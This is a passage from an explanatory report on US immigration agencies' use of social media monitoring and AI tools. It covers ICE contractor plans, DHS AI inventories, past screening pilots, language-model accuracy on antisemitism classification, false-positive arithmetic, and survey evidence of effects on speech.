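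The contractors would mainly locate people. They would search social media and commercial and police databases for addresses, vehicles, workplaces and associates, then send leads to ICE staff for review. The draft set a target of 30 minutes for developing the most urgent leads, including terrorism threats and escapees, and eight hours for the lowest-priority leads, which concerned people with a minor conviction or a significant arrest record. ICE could also request searches on a person's relatives, friends or coworkers if these might reveal the person's location.

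ICE limited contractors' online work to approved databases and sources open to the general public. It barred them from interacting with the people whose posts they read, assuming a real person's online identity, or using software to get around access restrictions.

None of the listed priorities concerns opinions, which makes the plan quite different from Catch and Revoke. But the draft also covers people who "otherwise meet ICE's law enforcement mission," which could include someone whose visa the State Department had revoked over a post.

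ICE had acted on the same idea in August 2018, when it changed an existing contract to add two social media analysts at each of the same two centers, according to a document published by the civil liberties group ACLU (2018). Parts of the 2025 draft also appear to be reused from older text, since its list of platforms includes Google+, which Google had closed to consumers in 2019.

ICE was only testing companies' interest at this stage. Its official notice, *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence/Social Media Contract* (2025), gave them until October 17 to respond. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists* reported that work could start in May 2026, but the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025) records no resulting contract.

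A contract for related work became public in December 2026. ICE had wanted a contractor to follow posts on nine platforms as they appeared and to keep a daily record of criticism. It then hired Amivero for up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). The contract looks more like a separate project than an outgrowth of the October request, because the October draft names 14 platforms and does not include logging criticism among its tasks.

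According to Focal News' *ICE Contractors Authorized to Track Social Media in Real Time* (2026), published the same month, an investigation by the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley and the Christian Science Monitor found that contractors can use facial recognition, locate users and build psychological profiles. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* that monitoring by two ICE units has prompted a First Amendment lawsuit. In one of the documents she describes, the agency says that people who want to opt out can stop posting.

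ICE has also used contractors to find its critics. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the agency had paid contractors millions to identify accounts it considered threatening, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary. ICE then subpoenaed social media companies for the names of the account holders. Reddit objected that its users were engaged in protected speech. Prosecutors had not brought charges in any of the cases. These searches don't depend on immigration status, so they can also reach US citizens.

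### What DHS discloses about its AI

Federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. DHS's January 2026 inventory had 238 entries, almost 40% more than its July 2025 inventory, and Hendrix attributes much of the growth to ICE. Law enforcement was the most common use, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

DHS classed 55 of the uses as "high-impact." The label applies when an AI system's output can serve as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess and monitor their effects, train staff and offer a way to appeal. The White House budget office told agencies to stop using any that did not comply by April 3, 2026.

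NexusXplore was on the high-impact list. CBP uses it to look for "potential threats and admissibility concerns." Admissibility concerns are possible reasons to refuse someone entry. The tool began operating on January 1, 2025. A year later, DHS still described the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and staff training as in progress, but it reported that an appeal process existed.

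DHS also answered "No" when asked whether NexusXplore involved personally identifiable information. That is hard to reconcile with a tool that looks for a traveler's accounts, phone numbers and email addresses, but the answer may refer only to the data used to train the AI.

The department's main reassurance is that an officer reviews the output and never relies on it alone. This review should catch some obvious mistakes, such as an account that belongs to someone else. But Just Security points out that people tend to defer to automated results, and that information can feed an investigation even after a human has reviewed it. Reviewers also mostly see what the software has selected, so although they can reject a bad match, they may be unable to tell if the tool flags posts in one language, or on one side of an argument, more often than others.

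DHS missed the April deadline and updated the inventory in July. By then it had generally filled in the missing safeguards, according to FedScoop, but it had also downgraded a few systems from high-impact. It gave no reason for downgrading one of them, a CBP app for verifying travelers' identities, and deleted the safeguards it had previously reported for the app. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had been happening between April and July with systems that had lacked information about safeguards.

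One clearly documented use of a language model at ICE is summarizing tips that the public submits online. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the summaries help staff find urgent tips sooner. Hendrix reports that the system uses technology from Palantir, a data analysis company, and can also sort and translate tips. DHS classed it as not high-impact. The tip entry is not evidence that ICE also summarizes or translates social media posts, though doing so would be technically similar. Hendrix also lists tools for reviewing social media and mobile device data among ICE's new AI applications, but doesn't specify whether they use language models.

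An agency may be using a tool that the inventory doesn't list. DHS includes only unclassified and non-sensitive uses, and it has left out many tools in the past. According to Lawfare, records released through a lawsuit show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory at the time listed 23.

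## What tests and surveys show about accuracy and effects on speech

US agencies have tested social media screening for about a decade, with mostly discouraging results. Those tests are too old to measure how well today's software works, but they show how little the agencies had done to check whether screening worked.

### The government's own evaluations

After the December 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, 25 senators asked DHS to check visa applicants' social media for links to terrorism. DHS started several pilot programs, and its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reviewed them in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017).

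In the first pilot, USCIS tested whether an automated search tool would turn up anything useful for deciding refugee applications. The public version of the review omits the numbers, but USCIS concluded that the applicants had little presence on the platforms the tool covered. In the second, which began in April 2016, applicants volunteered their account names and USCIS ran them through a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The accounts it returned didn't always match the applicants, so officers had to check them by hand. USCIS decided that manual review was better at finding accounts. ICE began a third pilot that August to screen visa applicants and keep monitoring them later.

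The inspector general complained that the pilots couldn't show whether screening worked because nobody had defined success. USCIS called the DARPA tool's matches too weak without having decided how good they needed to be. ICE had listed data to collect but had no plan for using it to judge the results. DHS agreed to set standards. The ACLU, describing USCIS records, says the pilots produced few or no results even though USCIS admitted that its threshold for flagging a post was low.

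ICE's next plan was much more ambitious. In 2017 it asked companies for an "overarching vetting" system to automate work that its staff did by hand, according to The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's Extreme Vetting* (2017). IAPP's *ICE drops machine learning extreme vetting tech request* reports that the software was supposed to predict whether a person would commit a crime or a terrorist act, or be a "positively contributing member of society." ICE expected it to flag at least 10,000 people a year, according to Privacy International's *US Immigration and Customs Enforcement abandons machine learning to identify terrorists*. A minimum is a strange requirement for a detection tool, since the right number of flags depends on how many dangerous people there are.

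Fifty-four technical experts told DHS that "no computational methods" could reliably or objectively assess the traits ICE wanted to measure, as reported in Business Insider's *The Trump administration's extreme vetting plan is being blasted*. ICE dropped the prediction software in May 2018, according to the Brennan Center's *ICE Abandons Efforts for Social Media Vetting Algorithm* (2018). Sharma (2019) writes that DHS turned the project into a $113 million labor contract with General Dynamics. ICE gave up before there was a system to test, so the episode produced no accuracy figures. Part of the experts' objection would apply even to a much better model, because there is no agreed way to measure who contributes positively to society.

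The most direct evidence on usefulness is a 2021 assessment by the National Counterterrorism Center, which helps screen visa applicants against intelligence records. It concluded that using applicants' social media account names had "very little impact on improving the screening accuracy of relevant systems." The State Department has required almost all visa applicants since 2019 to list the accounts they used in the previous five years. Emails in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles* show an intelligence official worrying that the assessment's wording would reflect badly on the practice, and colleagues discussing how to rewrite it. The administration finished its wider review in October 2021. The State Department withheld the final report in full, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's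 *DOS FOIA Response Letter* (2022).

The documents don't fully support the institute's description of the policy as "totally ineffective," because the center was judging only what the names added to its own screening. A consular officer who reads an applicant's posts might find things that an intelligence database doesn't contain.

Neither DHS nor the State Department appears to have published an accuracy test since Catch and Revoke began. The DHS inspector general announced a related audit in February 2026, but his letter to two senators describes the audit as covering how DHS collects, shares and secures personal data (Cuffari, 2026).

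### How well language models classify posts

Academic tests give a better idea of what newer software can do. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight freely downloadable language models on 11,315 tweets from 2019 to 2023 about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had labeled 17% of the tweets antisemitic, using the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which the State Department has adopted.

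The best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had an F1 score of 0.66 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of antisemitic tweets that are flagged. If both were 0.66, the model would miss a third of the antisemitic tweets, and a third of its flags would be wrong. On this dataset, it would wrongly flag about 7% of the tweets that aren't antisemitic. Even that score required running the model 30 times per tweet and taking a majority vote. The same model scored 0.73 on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, so the score depends a good deal on the test.

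All the models mislabeled some posts that quoted antisemitic language, reported on it as news, or expressed neutral or critical opinions. They also flagged proper names that resembled slurs and a typo for "likes" that spelled one. The results improved when the models were told to check for sarcasm and criticism, and to determine whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable and would probably make fewer such mistakes.

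Even a better model needs a definition of antisemitism to apply, and there are competing ones. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) compares the IHRA definition with the Jerusalem Declaration, which gives more weight to context and distinguishes critical statements that are not antisemitic in themselves. The study started from the IHRA definition, but applying it consistently required a codebook of 26 subcategories, with examples of what does and does not count under each. Under the IHRA definition, criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic, but calling the existence of a State of Israel a racist endeavor is one of its examples of antisemitism. The UAW and the other unions say the lead drafter of the definition the government uses has repeatedly objected to using it to punish protected political speech.

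The choice of definition also affected results in a study more closely related to terrorism. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small Llama model on sorting written reports of antisemitic incidents into types, including "condoning terrorism." GPT-4o showed promise, but both models needed substantial improvement. In one example, GPT-4o failed to recognize an incident as antisemitic from the description alone but labeled it correctly once the researchers supplied definitions.

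For their campus data, Halevy and colleagues used only incidents that both definitions would count as antisemitic. They left out reports whose only labels concerned Israel, including boycott and divestment activity. This made the test cleaner but excluded the kind of material that mattered in the visa cases, such as Rümeysa Öztürk's article calling for divestment.

Arabic poses further problems. *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (2025), a research review, points to the language's many dialects, complex grammar and rich word forms. *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (2025) names dialects as a key limitation of the models. A tool could therefore do well on Arabic overall but wrongly flag people who write in a particular dialect, such as Moroccan, more often than other Arabic writers.

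A model with a perfect score on labeled posts would match the annotators' labels every time, but the annotators weren't applying immigration law, so the score wouldn't settle the legal question. A post can be antisemitic without endorsing terrorism. Even the "condoning terrorism" label differs from the statute, because it covers encouraging, justifying or excusing the killing or harming of Jews. It could include a post that excused an ordinary assault on a Jewish person, which isn't terrorist activity, and it would exclude a post that praised a terrorist attack on some other group.

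Quotation, irony and reporting are hard to judge because the same words can express opposite views. Someone may post a Hamas statement to praise it, mock it, or document it for a newspaper, and the evidence of their intent may be in the rest of the thread, an image, or what they usually write. Since October 2026 the screening has covered foreign journalists, whose work includes quoting people they disagree with.

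### What happens when the target is rare

Suppose the government screens all 1.5 million foreign students in the United States. The other figures here are assumptions. Say 0.1% of the students, or 1,500 people, have posts that meet the test, and the tool flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | 2% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
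| False flags | 29,970 | about 1,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 4% | about 47% |

The tool in the first column classifies 98% of students correctly, but about 96% of its flags are wrong. Students who don't meet the test outnumber those who do by a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. When that error rate is 20 times lower, as in the second column, more than half the flags are still wrong.

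These rates are per person, but researchers usually measure errors per post, and a person can have thousands of posts. If a tool wrongly flagged one harmless post in 1,000, and its errors were independent, a student with 1,000 harmless posts would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. To keep that chance to 2%, the tool could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 50,000. In practice, fewer students would be affected, because errors would cluster among those who write about the Middle East.

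Defenders of screening reply that a person reviews each flag, so a false flag takes only some of an analyst's time. That is a reasonable answer, and the workload in the example is manageable. At half an hour each, 31,320 flags would take about 15,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight analysts.

For 90% of the students on the final list to meet the test, reviewers would have to keep all 1,350 correct flags and reject all but 150 of the false ones (99.5%). If they let through 10% of the false flags instead, about 3,000 students would wrongly stay on the list, and only 31% of those on it would meet the test. To be that accurate, reviewers would need to read the original language, see the whole conversation and apply a clear written standard. They also couldn't find the 150 students the tool had missed.

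A reviewer's doubts must also be able to stop a case, and they didn't stop Öztürk's. A cautious report can lead to a much stronger accusation. According to Boston trial documents quoted by UAW, the HSI report on Badar Khan Suri concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content." In his later finding, Rubio cited a DHS determination that Khan Suri was "actively supporting Hamas terrorism" and said the State Department deferred to DHS's assessment.

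Mistakes here also do more harm than in many other uses of automated detection, because a student whom reviewers fail to clear may be arrested. The Intercept's *The White House Asked Social Media Companies to Look for Terrorists* (2016) contrasted the search for terrorists with credit card fraud detection, where a false alarm usually means a phone call to the customer.

### Effects on speech

The unions suing over the program asked their own members whether it had changed how they used social media. Their survey described "viewpoint-driven monitoring" as the government monitoring for speech it considers critical of the Trump administration or Israel, supportive of Palestinians or terrorism, or hostile to the United States, among other things. Respondents who hadn't heard of this monitoring saw no further questions.

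| Union | Responses | Already aware | Aware members who changed their social media activity | Aware noncitizens who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Auto Workers | Over 1,000 | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) |
| Communications Workers of America | 223 | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| American Federation of Teachers | 1,655 | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |

Among members of the auto workers' union, many of whom work at universities, 384 had held back from posting at least once, 178 had removed posts and 122 had deleted accounts. Members most often restricted criticism of the Trump administration, followed by criticism of Israel or support for Palestinians. Of the 217 noncitizens who changed their behavior, all but six said they feared that they themselves would face immigration-related scrutiny or targeting. Many citizens also changed their behavior, often out of fear for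 noncitizens they knew. But some members, especially citizens, said the monitoring had led them to become more involved in the union.

The survey is good evidence that hundreds of people say they gave up lawful speech, but it can't show how common this is among foreign students or even union members. The plaintiffs commissioned it for a lawsuit, members chose whether to answer, and the wording presented the government's motive as a fact. People with strong reactions were probably more likely to respond, although the most frightened may have avoided a questionnaire about surveillance. The percentages are also higher because they leave out people who were unaware. The teachers' figure falls from 33% to 20% when it includes everyone who responded.

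The survey also can't isolate the effect of AI, because its description of the monitoring doesn't mention it. One member told the union that they had learned of the reported AI monitoring from the news. Another deleted posts about Palestine and gender identity before a trip abroad, mainly because of the arrests of Mahmoud Khalil and other graduate students. Those arrests came in the same month as the first reports of AI reviews, so it would be hard to separate the two fears even with a precise record of when people stopped posting. If the arrests matter more, a ban on AI tools would do little to bring the speech back.

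The three professors who testified in Boston provide some independent check, because government lawyers could question them and a judge could assess their answers. Their testimony shows that the fear changed what particular people did, but three people are too few to show how common this was. A study could avoid relying on memory by counting public posts by a large sample of foreign students before and after March 2025, with citizens at the same universities for comparison. It would miss private messages and any posts deleted before researchers collected them, and it couldn't show why someone stopped posting.

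Self-censorship makes the screening less informative. Of the 27 members of the auto workers' union who made a private account public in response to the monitoring, 26 had also taken steps to limit access to what they said. An officer who opens such an account may see only what its owner thought was safe to leave up.

### Evidence that screening has prevented harm

The government's totals for social media checks and visa revocations don't show how many threats the screening found that other checks missed. A revocation over a post about Charlie Kirk's killing, for example, doesn't show that the person was going to hurt anyone.

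Conservatives as well as civil liberties groups have doubted the benefits. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting* warned that a terrorist could leave incriminating accounts off the form, while honest applicants handed over information that officials would have to sort through. An article in The Atlantic argued that the government's own assessments contained no evidence that the checks had added value. It also cited a Cato Institute calculation that from 2002 to 2016, one in every 379 million decisions to admit a foreigner let in a deadly terrorist. At that rate, a tool with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 379,000 false flags for each such terrorist.

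Cato's figure is limited evidence against screening because it counts only attackers who got in and killed someone, leaving out anyone whom existing checks turned away. Officials may also have successes they can't discuss, and prevented attacks are hard to count. The National Counterterrorism Center's assessment is the strongest answer to that defense, because its staff had access to classified information and still saw that collecting account names improved screening very little. But they reached that view in 2021, before the government began asking applicants to make their accounts public and reading them so widely.
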